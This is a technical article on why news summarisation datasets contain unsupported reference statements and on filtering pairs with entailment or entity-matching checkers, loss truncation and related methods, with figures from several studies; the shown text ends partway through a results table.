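# Filtering training data with faithfulness scorers and its side effects

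## Why reference summaries contain unsupported statements

Automatic summarisation is the use of computers to turn long texts into short ones. Extractive programs join sentences or phrases copied from the text, while abstractive programs write new sentences. Since the mid-2010s, most abstractive programs have been neural networks that learn from examples. Each example pairs a source, the document to summarise, with a reference, the summary that the network learns to produce for it.

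A summarization network needs hundreds of thousands of pairs of source texts and reference summaries, too many to write for the purpose. Researchers have therefore taken them from news sites, using the headline, introduction or bullet points that journalists put above a story as its reference summary. Many of these references contain unsupported statements, which a reader could not infer from the source. Networks trained on them then produce unsupported statements of their own, which researchers call hallucinations. One remedy is pair filtering, in which an automatic checker scores every pair and the network trains only on those that score well. Whether this is sensible depends partly on what the unsupported statements are and how they got into the references.

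### Where the pairs come from

Gigaword is an archive of about 9.5 million newswire articles. In *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015) turned it into a summarisation dataset by using the first sentence of each article as the source and the headline as the reference. Many of these pairs were plainly spurious, so they dropped a pair if the two texts had no content word in common or if the headline contained a byline, editing marks, a question mark or a colon. About 4 million pairs remained, with sources averaging 31 words and headlines averaging 8.

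CNN/DailyMail was first built to test machine reading comprehension. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, along with the bullet points published with them. They made questions by blanking out one name in a bullet, which a machine had to fill in from the article. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) adapted the dataset for summarisation by putting each story's bullets back in their original order and treating them as a summary of several sentences.

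Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built XSum from 226,711 BBC articles dated 2010 to 2017, as described in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* A BBC article opens with a one-sentence introduction, typically written by the article's author. They used that sentence as the reference and the remaining text as the source. They wanted a dataset that a program could not solve by copying, and they succeeded. In XSum, 36% of the words in the references do not occur in the source, compared with 17% for both CNN and the Daily Mail.

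*XL-Sum* (Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2021) applies much the same method to BBC sites in 44 languages. Hasan and colleagues found that the first line of a page often held the author's name or a date, so they used the bold paragraph near the top as the summary. They used everything else, including picture captions but not the headline, as the source.

None of these journalists was summarising the text that ended up as the source. A headline or a bullet may be written to attract clicks; one CNN/DailyMail reference reads, in full, "Bachelorette spoiler alert". An opening sentence introduces the people, the place and the occasion, and journalists write the paragraphs after it for readers who have already seen it. Removing the opening from the source therefore removes any details that appeared only there.

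*Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) includes a short example from XSum. The source begins "Archibald, 22, dominated the event" and names the Dutch and Belgian riders who came second and third. It also mentions that the Scottish cyclist had won a pursuit title 24 hours earlier and gold at the Rio Olympics. According to the reference summary, British Olympic champion Katie Archibald won the omnium at the European track championships in Paris, her second title in two nights.

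Much of this follows from the source. A Scottish rider is British, a gold medallist in Rio is an Olympic champion, and the 24 hours account for the two nights. But the source does not mention "Katie", "omnium", the European championships or Paris. These four details are presumably true, but a network cannot derive them from the source alone. The phrase "the event" also refers to a sentence that is no longer there.

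### How often human judges find it

XSum has been studied most closely. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three trained annotators mark unsupported words in the references of 500 test articles. All three marked at least one word in 76.9% of the references. Nearly all of these references contained extrinsic hallucination, which adds information that the source lacks (73.1% of all references). Intrinsic hallucination, which misuses information in the source, appeared in 7.4%.

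Hasan and colleagues asked a simpler question about XL-Sum, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, which was whether the summary contains anything that a reader cannot infer from the article. They counted a reference if either of two evaluators answered yes. *How well do you know your summarization datasets?* (Tejaswin, Naik and Liu, 2021) sampled 200 pairs from each of three datasets and gave each pair one label. The figures below add up the labels for a missing entity, missing evidence, and an incomplete or irrelevant reference. There are two more counts for Gigaword. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) classified 300 headlines by hand, and *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation* (Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki, 2020) had three judges assess 1,000 pairs and used the majority view.

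| Dataset | Judged by | References not fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| XSum | Maynez and colleagues | 76.9% |
| XSum | Hasan and colleagues | 71.7% |
| XSum | Tejaswin and colleagues | 55% |
| XL-Sum (English) | Hasan and colleagues | 37.4% |
| Gigaword | Tejaswin and colleagues | 44.5% |
| Gigaword | Kang and Hashimoto | 35% |
| Gigaword | Matsumaru and colleagues | 29.7% |
| CNN/DailyMail | Hasan and colleagues | 24.6% |
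| CNN/DailyMail | Tejaswin and colleagues | 18% |

The ranking of the datasets is stable, with XSum worst and CNN/DailyMail best, but the measured rates of unsupported content vary. Much of that variation probably comes from how much background knowledge a judge may use. In an XL-Sum pair that Guo and colleagues reprint, the source reports 10 job losses in Haverfordwest and 20 in Cumbria, while the reference has 30 jobs at risk in Pembrokeshire and the Lake District. The total follows from adding the source's figures, but whether "Pembrokeshire" is supported depends on whether the judge may use outside knowledge that Haverfordwest is there. Tejaswin and colleagues, labeling independently, at first agreed on only about 70% of their labels.

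Most of the additions are also small. In XL-Sum, more than three quarters of the references with extra information added things like a first name, a job title or the long form of an acronym, such as "Joe" before "Biden". Outright contradictions are rare. Hasan and colleagues found none in their XSum sample and a rate of 1.2% in CNN/DailyMail.

### When the source is cut short

The writers of Gigaword's headlines had the whole article to work from, but the dataset supplies only its first sentence, which is 6.6% of the words. Matsumaru and colleagues therefore repeated their judgement with the full article as the source, and the share of headlines that followed from the source rose from 70.3% to 92.8%. On JAMUL, a Japanese headline corpus, it rose from 61.4% with the first three sentences to 94.2% with the full text.

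About three quarters of the apparent noise in Gigaword, then, comes from the task setting, where the headline was fine but the source was too short to support it. A filter would discard these pairs, although giving the network more of the article would fix them. Matsumaru and colleagues decided against longer inputs because they take more compute to train on and might lower the quality of the headlines, and because their Japanese training corpus includes only three sentences per article.

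The same repair would not work for XSum, because the missing text is the reference itself, and restoring it to the source would reduce the task to copying the first line. A partial repair may be possible. XL-Sum also draws on BBC articles and uses the introductory paragraph as the reference, but the same judges found about half XSum's rate of unsupported references. One plausible reason is that XL-Sum keeps captions and other stray text in the source, where some of the names would reappear, though nobody in these studies tested this.

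### Why training rewards a guess

A summarisation network writes one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the source d and the words so far. Standard training, known as maximum-likelihood training, adjusts the network to make the reference s as probable as possible, or equivalently to minimise the log loss:

loss(d, s) = −Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | d, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

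If the source determines the next word, the network can learn to give that word a probability near 1, and the loss at that step falls almost to zero. The network generally can't learn to predict an unsupported word this confidently. Kang and Hashimoto give the example of a Gigaword sentence about Microsoft unveiling a new operating system, whose headline ends with "Thursday" even though the sentence mentions no day.

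Suppose that one headline in five of this kind ends with "Thursday", and that nothing in the sources distinguishes those headlines from the rest. A network that gives the word a probability of 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50 at that position (using natural logarithms and lumping all other continuations together). A network that gives it 0.01 has an average loss of 0.93. At a probability of zero, the loss becomes infinite the first time "Thursday" appears. The average loss is lowest when the network's probability for "Thursday" matches the rate at which the references add it, and the loss function does not reward leaving the day out.

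In Kang and Hashimoto's sample, headlines that required facts beyond the source sentence had an average log loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for headlines that followed from it. A minority of pairs therefore contributes a disproportionate share of the training loss. However, *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) reports only a marginal difference between clean and noisy examples in its own datasets. The argument about guessing holds even if the gap is small, as long as unsupported words occur in a predictable kind of place.

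The network learns the pattern of adding details (a first name here, a city there) without the reporter's knowledge of which name or which city. Maynez and colleagues checked the hallucinations of four summarisation systems against outside evidence such as Wikipedia and found that over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong, even though the additions in the training references were presumably true. The references cannot be the only cause, though, because the same systems misused information from the source in 17% to 20% of their summaries, more than twice the rate in the references.

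In a related argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the training and evaluation of language models in general reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The problem in summarisation has persisted with larger pretrained models. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on summaries by clinicians nearly doubled its hallucinations compared with prompting alone, and unsupported medical procedures rose from 2 to 11. The argument above would predict this increase, but the experiment does not show how much of it came from unsupported statements in the clinicians' summaries.

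### Pair filtering and its checkers

Let D be the set of training pairs (d, s), and let g be a checker that gives each pair a score, higher when the source seems to support the reference. Pair filtering with threshold t keeps

D_t = {(d, s) ∈ D : g(d, s) > t}

and discards the rest. The pass rate is |D_t| / |D|. If four pairs score 0.95, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10, a threshold of 0.5 keeps two of them, for a pass rate of 50%, and a threshold of 0.9 keeps one. The threshold can also be a rank. Guo and colleagues remove the lowest-scoring quarter under each of three checkers and keep the pairs that survive all three.

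Filtering removes whole article-summary pairs, so a single unsupported first name in the reference removes the article and every supported word in the reference from training. Filtering also changes both which pairs remain and how many, so a fair test compares the filtered model with a random-subset control, a model trained on a random sample of the same size. Matsumaru et al. and Guo et al. both report more faithful output after filtering.

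Most faithfulness scoring uses one of two kinds of checker. One kind is an entailment model, or natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. If the source is the first text and the reference is the second, the probability of "follows" can serve as g. For the Archibald pair, a good model might return 0.08 for "follows", 0.90 for "neither" and 0.02 for "contradicts", and any threshold above 0.08 would drop the pair.

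Entity matching is cruder. A program lists the named entities in the reference (people, places, organisations and so on) and looks for each one in the source. Entity precision is the share it finds. In the Archibald reference, it might list "British", "Katie Archibald", "European Track Championships" and "Paris". If a surname alone counts as a match, the score is 1 out of 4, or 0.25. "British" counts as unsupported even though it follows from "Scottish", and the program ignores "omnium" because it is not a name. A reference claiming that Kirsten Wild beat Archibald would score 1.0 because both names are in the source, though an entailment model might catch the error.

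Other designs exist. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, generate questions from a summary and test whether the source yields the same answers.

### What the measures measure

Faithfulness is the degree to which a text is supported by its source, while factuality is truth in the world. One article in the study by Maynez and colleagues covers the London mayoral race without giving the year, so a summary that adds "2016" is factual but unfaithful. A summary can also be faithful but false if it repeats an error in the source. Of the outputs of the best system in that study, 26.9% were faithful and 34.7% were faithful or factual, so 7.8% were factual but unfaithful. Checkers of the kind described above compare a summary only with its source, so they measure faithfulness.

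ROUGE measures the word overlap between a generated summary and the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. The usual score combines precision and recall into one number out of 100. If the reference is "Archibald wins omnium gold in Paris", the output "Archibald wins gold" has a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/6, which gives a ROUGE-1 score of 67. The output "Archibald wins omnium silver in Paris" names the wrong medal but scores 83, because its precision and recall are both 5/6.

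ROUGE doesn't take the source into account, so it is a weak measure of faithfulness. Across the summaries that Maynez and colleagues collected, ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation of 0.20 with human judgements of faithfulness, against 0.43 for an entailment model. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) concludes from human ratings that low-quality references may also understate how well models perform. If the test references contain unsupported details, a model trained on filtered data can lose ROUGE points because it has stopped guessing them.

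Two further measures describe copying. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, match a summary against its source from left to right, each time taking the longest run of words that the two share. If F is the set of these runs and |S| is the length of the summary in words, then

copied-word share = (1/|S|) Σ |f|, and density = (1/|S|) Σ |f|², summing over the runs f in F.

A ten-word summary with copied runs of 3 and 4 words has a copied-word share of 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. If the seven copied words were scattered singly, the share would still be 0.7 but the density would drop to 0.7; in one unbroken run, they would give a density of 4.9. Lower values indicate a more abstractive summary, meaning one that rewords its source more. But an invented detail such as "Paris" lowers both values just as a synonym does, so removing unsupported references will tend to raise the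 copied-word share of the training data even if the checker isn't biased toward copying.

Papers often call the copied-word share "coverage", which is easily confused with content coverage, the amount of the source's important information that a summary includes. Tejaswin and colleagues describe one way to measure content coverage, the Pyramid method, in which annotators break reference summaries into small units of content and count how many a reader can infer from the summary under test. The Archibald reference might give four units: she won the omnium, it was at the European championships, it was her second title in two nights, and she is an Olympic champion. A summary that copied only the source's 14-word sentence about Rio would have a copied-word share of 1.0, a density of 14 and perfect faithfulness, but it would cover only one of the four units.

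## The case for removing unsupported pairs

If a network adds unsupported details because its references do, the simplest remedy is to stop training it on those references. The network, the loss function and the procedure for generating summaries can stay the same. The checker runs once over the dataset before training, so the finished model needs no extra computation.

Suppose again that 20 of every 100 headlines of a certain kind end with "Thursday" although their sources mention no day. A checker rejects nine-tenths of these, along with a tenth of the other 80 by mistake, which leaves 2 headlines with "Thursday" and 72 without. The probability of "Thursday" that minimises the loss falls from 0.20 to 2/74, or about 0.03. So even a fairly inaccurate checker can remove most of the reward for guessing, though in this example it discards 26 pairs, 8 of which had nothing wrong with them.

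Changing the model leaves unsupported references in the training data. Matsumaru and colleagues list several such changes that other researchers had tried by 2020, including feeding the network extracted facts alongside the source, rewarding it for output that follows from the source, and using an entailment model to re-rank its candidate summaries. Each of these needs additional components, and as long as the network also trains on the original references, the ordinary loss still trains it to guess.

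### Networks reproduce the habits of their references

Some of the evidence for this is visible in individual headlines. Matsumaru and colleagues reprint an unsupported pair in which an article about Lazio and Roma has the headline "Football: Italian Serie A table". They also examined UniLM, a pretrained model that then had the highest ROUGE scores on Gigaword. Given a sentence about Wigan securing one of its best players, UniLM produced "english football league tables".

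The same thing happens outside summarisation. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) studied chatbots that should base their replies on a short passage of text. Two linguists labelled 200 human-written replies from each of three datasets and found that 62% to 67% contained something the passage did not support. After training on these datasets, the language model GPT-2 gave unsupported replies 79% to 82% of the time.

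One system in the study, CTRL, had extra input markers to steer it towards supported content. Its hallucination rate was lower than that of its training data on only one of the three datasets (36% against 62%). Even there, 42% of its replies were faithful but uncooperative, mostly because they copied large parts of the passage without regard to the conversation. Results like this make cleaning the data look attractive. But GPT-2's hallucination rate was higher than that of its training data, so the data can't be the whole cause, and Dziri and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the models.

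*Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, 2019) examined the task of turning structured data into sentences. In a standard dataset for this task, up to 40% of the examples omitted or added information. Training on a cleaned version cut the rate of factual errors by up to 97%. Cleaning an example differs from removing it, but both depend on the premise that better pairs lead to better output.

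Results from clinical summarization fit the premise too. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, training on clinicians' summaries raised a Llama model's ratings for fluency from 4.05 to 4.53 and for coherence from 3.83 to 4.43, but lowered its rating for consistency with the source from 4.08 to 3.03. The model seems to have learned to write like the clinicians and also to add information that isn't in the source.

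### Filtering by entailment

Matsumaru and colleagues built a filter for headlines in English and Japanese. For English, they started with a version of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, that was already trained on MultiNLI, a large general collection of entailment examples. They then took the Gigaword pairs that at least two of their three judges had labelled the same way, as "entail" or "non-entail", and used 761 for further training and 179 for testing. The classifier labelled 91.7% of the test pairs correctly. About three quarters of the labelled pairs were supported, so answering "entail" every time would have scored roughly 75%.

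The guidelines allowed judges to accept loose wording but required the source to support the facts. "70,000 employees" counted as supported by a source with the figure 69,700. "Three foreign boxers join British stable" counted as unsupported because the source mentions three title contenders and a British promoter but not where the boxers came from.

Japanese had no large equivalent of MultiNLI, so crowd workers labelled 12,000 pairs from JNC, a corpus of 1.8 million newspaper articles and headlines. Five workers read each pair, and Matsumaru and colleagues kept the 6,711 pairs on which at least four agreed. They trained a Japanese BERT model (an earlier relative of RoBERTa) on three quarters of these, and it classified 83.9% of the rest correctly. That figure is probably too high, because the test excluded the pairs that people had found hard to judge.

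The classifiers passed 2,695,325 Gigaword pairs, or 71%, close to the 70.3% that the human judges had accepted. They passed only 841,640 JNC pairs, or 49%. The judges had accepted 61.4% on JAMUL, the test corpus for the Japanese models, so either JNC is noisier than JAMUL or the Japanese classifier was too strict.

Filtering shrinks the training set, so Matsumaru and colleagues also restored it to its original size through self-training. They used the model trained on the filtered set to write new headlines for the articles whose original headlines the classifier had rejected. They then added these pairs to the filtered set and trained a new network on the result. This method recovers the discarded articles but not their original headlines.

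All the networks compared were six-layer Transformers, the standard design for generating text, with identical settings. In the table below, the entailment ratio is the share of generated headlines that the classifier accepts. The support score is the same measure as the copied-word share, which is the share of words in a generated headline that also occur in the source.

| Test set | Training data | Pairs | ROUGE-1 | Support score | Entailment ratio | Truthful (human) |
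|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | Full | 3.8M | 35.80 | 75.38 | 85.78% | 77.06% |
| Gigaword | Filtered | 2.7M | 35.24 | 77.61 | 91.50% | not judged |
| Gigaword | Filtered and refilled | 3.8M | 35.85 | 79.91 | 93.56% | 85.32% |
| JAMUL | Full | 1.7M | 48.08 | 89.10 | 90.29% | 89.91% |
| JAMUL | Filtered | 0.8M | 46.08 | 90.14 | 95.67% | not judged |
| JAMUL | Filtered and refilled | 1.7M | 45.62 | 90.65 | 96.26% | 92.66% |

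Filtering lowered ROUGE more in Japanese than in English. On the English Gigaword data, it lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.56 points, and refilling recovered the loss. On the Japanese JAMUL data, it lowered ROUGE-1 by 2.00 points, and refilling lowered it by another 0.46. Matsumaru and colleagues describe the overall results as showing "no clear difference", which is fair for English but hard to accept for Japanese. They suspect that the filter left too few Japanese pairs for self-training to work, or that the rejected articles differ in style from the rest.

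A small drop in ROUGE does not necessarily mean a model's headlines are less truthful, since ROUGE-1 correlated only weakly (0.19) with the support score across UniLM's headlines.

The automatic measures of support all improved, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The entailment ratio comes from the same classifier that chose the training data, so a network that had only learned to produce what the classifier accepts would also score well. Matsumaru and colleagues acknowledge that the result may seem natural for this reason. The support score doesn't have that problem, but it also rewards plain copying.

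The remaining evidence is a human judgement, which is independent of both but very small. One person read 109 headlines from each model on each test set. On Gigaword, which is in English, they judged 84 of the baseline's headlines truthful and 93 of the refilled model's. On JAMUL, which is in Japanese, the counts were 98 and 101. If the two models were equally truthful and the samples independent, a gap of nine or more would still turn up about one time in eight, and a gap of three or more about half the time. Nobody judged the models trained on the filtered data without refilling, so the human evidence is for filtering and self-training together.

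Individual examples show the intended effect. In one, the source reports that suspected Muslim militants killed five men from a village patrol, and names no place. The baseline's headline put the killings in Kashmir, although according to Matsumaru and colleagues they happened in southern Egypt. The refilled model left the location out. The baseline also added "dollar lower against yen" to a headline about Tokyo stocks. This was plausible, since the dollar tends to fall against the yen when those stocks rise, but nothing in the source confirmed it.

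### Filtering by names

*Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Nan, Nallapati and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simpler filter that needs no human labels. It uses spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, to find named entities in the reference, then looks for them in the source. An entity matches if any part of it, other than a word like "the", appears in the source, regardless of capitalization. "Barack Obama" in the reference therefore matches "Obama" in the source, and "Harvard University" matches "Harvard".

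The filter covers people, places, buildings, organisations, events, and national, religious or political groups. It ignores dates, times and numbers, because people write these in so many ways that a failed match is weak evidence of an unsupported detail. A headline with an invented "Thursday" would therefore pass, but the reference about Katie Archibald would fail because of "Paris" alone.

If the reference has several sentences, the filter deletes only those with an unmatched entity and keeps the article paired with the rest. This may leave a pronoun such as "he" without the name it refers to. If the reference has only one sentence and that sentence has an unmatched entity, the filter must remove the whole pair.

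The filter deleted about 3% of the sentences in CNN/DailyMail references, which average almost four sentences each, but only 321 of 287,112 pairs. Every XSum reference is a single sentence, so the same rule cut the training set from 203,540 pairs to 135,155, a loss of 34%.

Nan and colleagues then trained BART-large, a pretrained summarisation model, on the unfiltered and filtered versions of each dataset. The table gives averages over five runs per version. Entity recall is the share of entities in the reference that the generated summary also mentions.

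| Dataset | Training pairs | Entity precision | ROUGE-1 | Entity recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | 922,500 → 855,975 | 97.0% → 98.0% | 47.7 → 47.7 | 68.5% → 67.7% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 287,112 → 286,791 | 99.4% → 99.9% | 43.7 → 43.4 | 75.4% → 74.9% |
| XSum | 203,540 → 135,155 | 93.6% → 98.2% | 45.6 → 45.4 | 80.3% → 79.6% |

The XSum result is probably the best single piece of evidence for removal. The share of generated entities with no match in the source fell from 6.4% to 1.8%, and training on a third fewer pairs lowered ROUGE-1 by only 0.2 points. Entity recall fell slightly on all three datasets, so the filtered models left out a few more of the names in the references. On XSum, though, the combined score still rose, because the share of generated entities that also appear in the reference increased from 73.3% to 77.3%.

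However, Nan and colleagues tested both models only on articles that pass the same filter, 7,574 out of 11,299 for XSum. They did this because a model could otherwise get credit for inventing an unsupported name that appears in the reference. That makes sense for entity recall, but entity precision compares the output only with the source, so they could have measured it on every article.

In the missing third of the articles, the opening sentence contained a name that appears nowhere else in the article. A model trained on unfiltered data probably invents names more often for these articles. If so, the test understates the gain in precision. It probably also understates the loss of ROUGE, because some of the invented names would match the reference.

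One test article covers a study of coffee drinking among people in Italy and the Netherlands. The model trained on all pairs wrote that these people were more likely to drink fewer cups than people in the UK. The source does not mention the UK, so the comparison is made up, though it is a natural one for a model trained on thousands of BBC introductions. Two of the three entities match the source, which gives an entity precision of 0.67.

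The filtered model instead wrote that, according to scientists, the desire to drink coffee "may be encoded in our DNA". The reference reads "Researchers have identified a gene that appears to curb coffee consumption." The new summary drops the invented comparison and, like the reference, is about genetics. But the sentence contains no entity of the types that the filter covers, so entity matching cannot test it. A desire for coffee in our DNA is also not quite the same finding as a gene that curbs consumption.

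Nan and colleagues also changed the model. Training it to identify the important names in the source, as an extra task, left entity precision on XSum at 98.2%. Making it list names before writing each summary raised precision to 99.0%, but ROUGE-1 fell from 45.4 to 43.4. Both experiments used the filtered data, and filtering had already produced most of the improvement with a smaller drop in ROUGE.

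Other methods may also need clean data to work. Xiao and Carenini (2022), in *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*, gave PEGASUS, another pretrained summarisation model, a mechanism for copying whole names from the source. With the original XSum data, this raised entity precision only from 41.2% to 41.9%. When they removed every pair with an unmatched entity from both the training and the test data, the same mechanism raised it from 77.3% to 84.3%. The two experiments used different sets of test articles, so the levels are not comparable, but the gain was ten times as large with the filtered data. This is probably because a network benefits little from a copying mechanism when most of its references contain names that it cannot copy.

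Xiao and Carenini's filter removed much more data, however. It kept 42,481 of 204,017 XSum pairs, or 21%, while Nan and colleagues kept 66%. It seems to cover more kinds of entity, since Xiao and Carenini count 2.7 entities per XSum reference and Nan and colleagues count 2.1. It also kept only 37% of the CNN/DailyMail pairs, because it dropped the whole pair where Nan and colleagues dropped a sentence. The claim that filtering removes little data therefore depends a good deal on the matching rule.

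### Filtering with newer checkers

Later filters work in much the same way, although Guo and colleagues combine three checkers and other researchers have applied entailment filtering to many languages at once. The bigger change is in how many pairs a model needs. A summarisation model trained from scratch may perform worse if it loses half its data, but a large pretrained language model can learn the task from a few thousand examples, so someone with 100,000 pairs can discard nearly all of them and still have enough.

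In *Less is More*, Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas (2026) tested this on biomedical articles, using each article's abstract as its reference. Although authors write their own abstracts, earlier studies of medical papers found abstracts with missing harms, inconsistent numbers and conclusions stronger than the results.

Paraskevopoulou and colleagues scored a random pool of 100,000 pairs with AlignScore, a learned measure of how well one text supports another. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on the 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 highest-scoring pairs. They also trained a control model on a random subset of each size, and another model on the whole pool. All the models then summarised the same 500 articles.

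Training on the best-scoring 5% of the data gave better results than training on the whole pool on three measures of support. At 5,000 pairs, the selected data gave an average AlignScore of 0.883, against 0.825 for the control and 0.828 for the whole pool. AlignScore was also used to select the data, so the other two checkers are more informative. FineSurE, which uses a large language model (here Gemini 2.5 Flash) to look for errors sentence by sentence, gave 0.957 for the selected data, 0.913 for the control and 0.935 for the whole pool. On SummaC, an entailment checker, the differences were small, at 0.398, 0.392 and 0.391 respectively.

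The fourth measure, G-Eval, averages Gemini's ratings for consistency, coherence and relevance. The whole pool scored higher on it, at 0.874 against 0.849 for the selected 5,000 pairs. At 1,000 and 2,000 pairs, the selected data scored slightly below the random control. Very strict selection can apparently make summaries better supported but worse in other ways.

Combining checkers helped in a smaller experiment. From a pool of 5,000 pairs, Paraskevopoulou and colleagues chose the 1,000 with the best average rank across the four measures. The resulting model beat the random control on all four measures, and it matched or beat a model trained on the whole pool. However, they used no human judges and tested only one base model. They also warn that selecting by an automatic score may favour whatever raises that score and make the training data less varied.

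Filtering has even less of a downside when a machine writes the training pairs, because replacing a rejected pair takes only a little more computation. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing fine-tuning data, generates questions and answers from a document and checks each answer against the passage it came from, with a threshold of 0.7 in its example settings. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a similar step for instructions and answers generated from web-scale text. A 3.8-billion-parameter judge model rates each pair from 1 to 5, and only pairs rated 4 or higher remain. The scale mainly measures relevance, but in practice the judge also removes answers with no basis in the source document.

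Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this for summarisation in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*. They replaced the original reference summaries with new ones written by four language models for CNN/DailyMail, XSum and SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations. GPT-4o then marked every span that was inconsistent with the source, and a summary passed if it had no marks. Of the 111,897 summaries, 57% passed. The pass rate ranged from 17% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on SAMSum to 83% for an 8-billion-parameter one on CNN/DailyMail.

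Huang and colleagues' baseline is plain pair filtering, since it trains only on the summaries that passed. They did not train a model on all the summaries, so their results do not show how much the filter helped. They found that the rejected summaries were still useful. When they added these to the training data and penalised the model for the words GPT-4o had marked, the larger Llama model's G-Eval consistency score on the conversations rose from 4.58 to 4.75.

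## The case for keeping every pair and limiting what it teaches

An unsupported reference is rarely entirely wrong. The one about Katie Archibald contains four details that its source doesn't support, but it also shows the form of a BBC introduction, which leads with the result, identifies the winner and puts the win in context. A network could learn that form from the pair if training ignored the four details. Some researchers therefore keep every pair and limit what the network learns from the bad ones.

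There is some evidence that discarding pairs hurts performance. *CaPE* (Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) trained BART on only the 50,270 of 204,017 XSum pairs with high entity precision. ROUGE-1 was 41.7, compared with 45.7 when training on every pair, and the share of the reference's entities that the output mentioned was 43% rather than 54%. Nan and colleagues lost only 0.2 points of ROUGE-1, but they kept 66% of the pairs and tested only on articles that pass their filter. Part of the larger drop in *CaPE* occurs because the model stops guessing names, and some of the rest may come from training on a quarter of the data. A control trained on a random subset of the same size would have shown whether it did.

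Filtering can leave languages with small datasets with very few training pairs. In *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022) ran an entailment model over the training pairs in XL-Sum. The pass rate ranged from 69% for Japanese to 28% for Punjabi, and in Scottish Gaelic only 557 of 1,313 pairs passed.

### Ignoring the references that are hardest to predict

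Loss truncation, which Kang and Hashimoto proposed, needs no checker. The network first trains on every pair in the ordinary way, a stage they call hotstarting. The program then keeps a record of recent losses, finds the value q that a fraction c of them exceed, and skips any pair above it:

truncated loss(d, s) = loss(d, s) if loss(d, s) < q, and 0 otherwise.

The hotstart matters because losses early in training are a poor guide to which references are bad. It also lets the network learn fluent phrasing from pairs that it will later skip.

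In the "Thursday" example, a network that gives the word a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61 at that position when the headline includes the word and 0.22 when it doesn't. Headlines with "Thursday" are therefore more likely to exceed the cut-off. Once training skips them, the network gives the word a lower probability, which raises their loss further.

The theory behind the method concerns total variation distance, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the best possible classifier could tell the network's output from human references. Kang and Hashimoto prove that

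TV² ≤ ½ KL(p_t ‖ p̂) + 2c + c²

Here p̂ is the network's distribution, p_t is the distribution of references after removing a fraction c, and KL is the network's excess log loss on the remaining references. Suppose a network matches 90% of the references perfectly and never produces the other 10%. The true distance is 0.1. The bound for ordinary log loss is infinite, while the truncated bound is √0.21, or about 0.46.

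However, Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6 for Gigaword. The right-hand side of the bound is then at least 1.56, and since the distance cannot exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing. They found that only 35% of the headlines needed new facts, so at least two-fifths of the skipped pairs must have been sound.

The experimental results are better than this suggests. Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information the article contained. The truncated network averaged 3.79, a standard network with beam search (the usual search for a highly probable output) averaged 3.51, and the human headlines averaged 3.63. But the truncated network's headlines were picked from the most probable tenth of many samples. The comparison doesn't include a standard network with the same selection method, so it can't separate the effect of training from that of selection. When both networks used plain sampling,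 truncation raised a quality score based on human ratings from 0.58 to 0.70. This is evidence that truncation itself helps, though quality is broader than faithfulness.

The main objection is that a high loss can mean a reference is hard but correct. For example, a network that can't add will give a low probability to the total in the XL-Sum reference that adds 10 and 20 job losses to get 30. Conversely, some unsupported statements are easy to predict. In Cochrane, a dataset of medical reviews with plain-language summaries, many references give the date to which the evidence is current, although the source doesn't mention it. The wording of that sentence barely varies, so only the date is hard to predict.

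Flores and Cohan, in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, measured how well loss separates good references from bad. After one pass through the XSum training data, references with an unsupported entity had an average loss of 0.049, compared with 0.043 for the others. The gap was wider in Cochrane, at 0.651 compared with 0.437, but the two groups still overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them cleanly.

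They then tried ranking references by the loss on their entities alone. This gave a much clearer signal in Cochrane, where the loss averaged 1.592 for unsupported entities and 0.331 for supported ones. In XSum the order was reversed, with averages of 0.946 for unsupported entities and 1.354 for supported ones. Truncating by entity loss would therefore tend to skip the wrong references in XSum, the dataset that most needs cleaning.

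### Dropping a sentence or dropping the pair

Flores and Cohan also compared truncation with two simple cleaning rules. One deletes only the reference sentences that contain an unsupported entity, such as a name, date or number that the source lacks, and the other discards the whole pair. They fine-tuned BART on five datasets, two of which (MedEasi and ASSET) pair single sentences with simpler versions. The table gives the share of outputs with at least one unsupported entity.

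| Dataset | All pairs | Loss truncation | Truncation by entity loss | Drop sentence | Drop pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% | 42.1% | 37.1% |
| MedEasi | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
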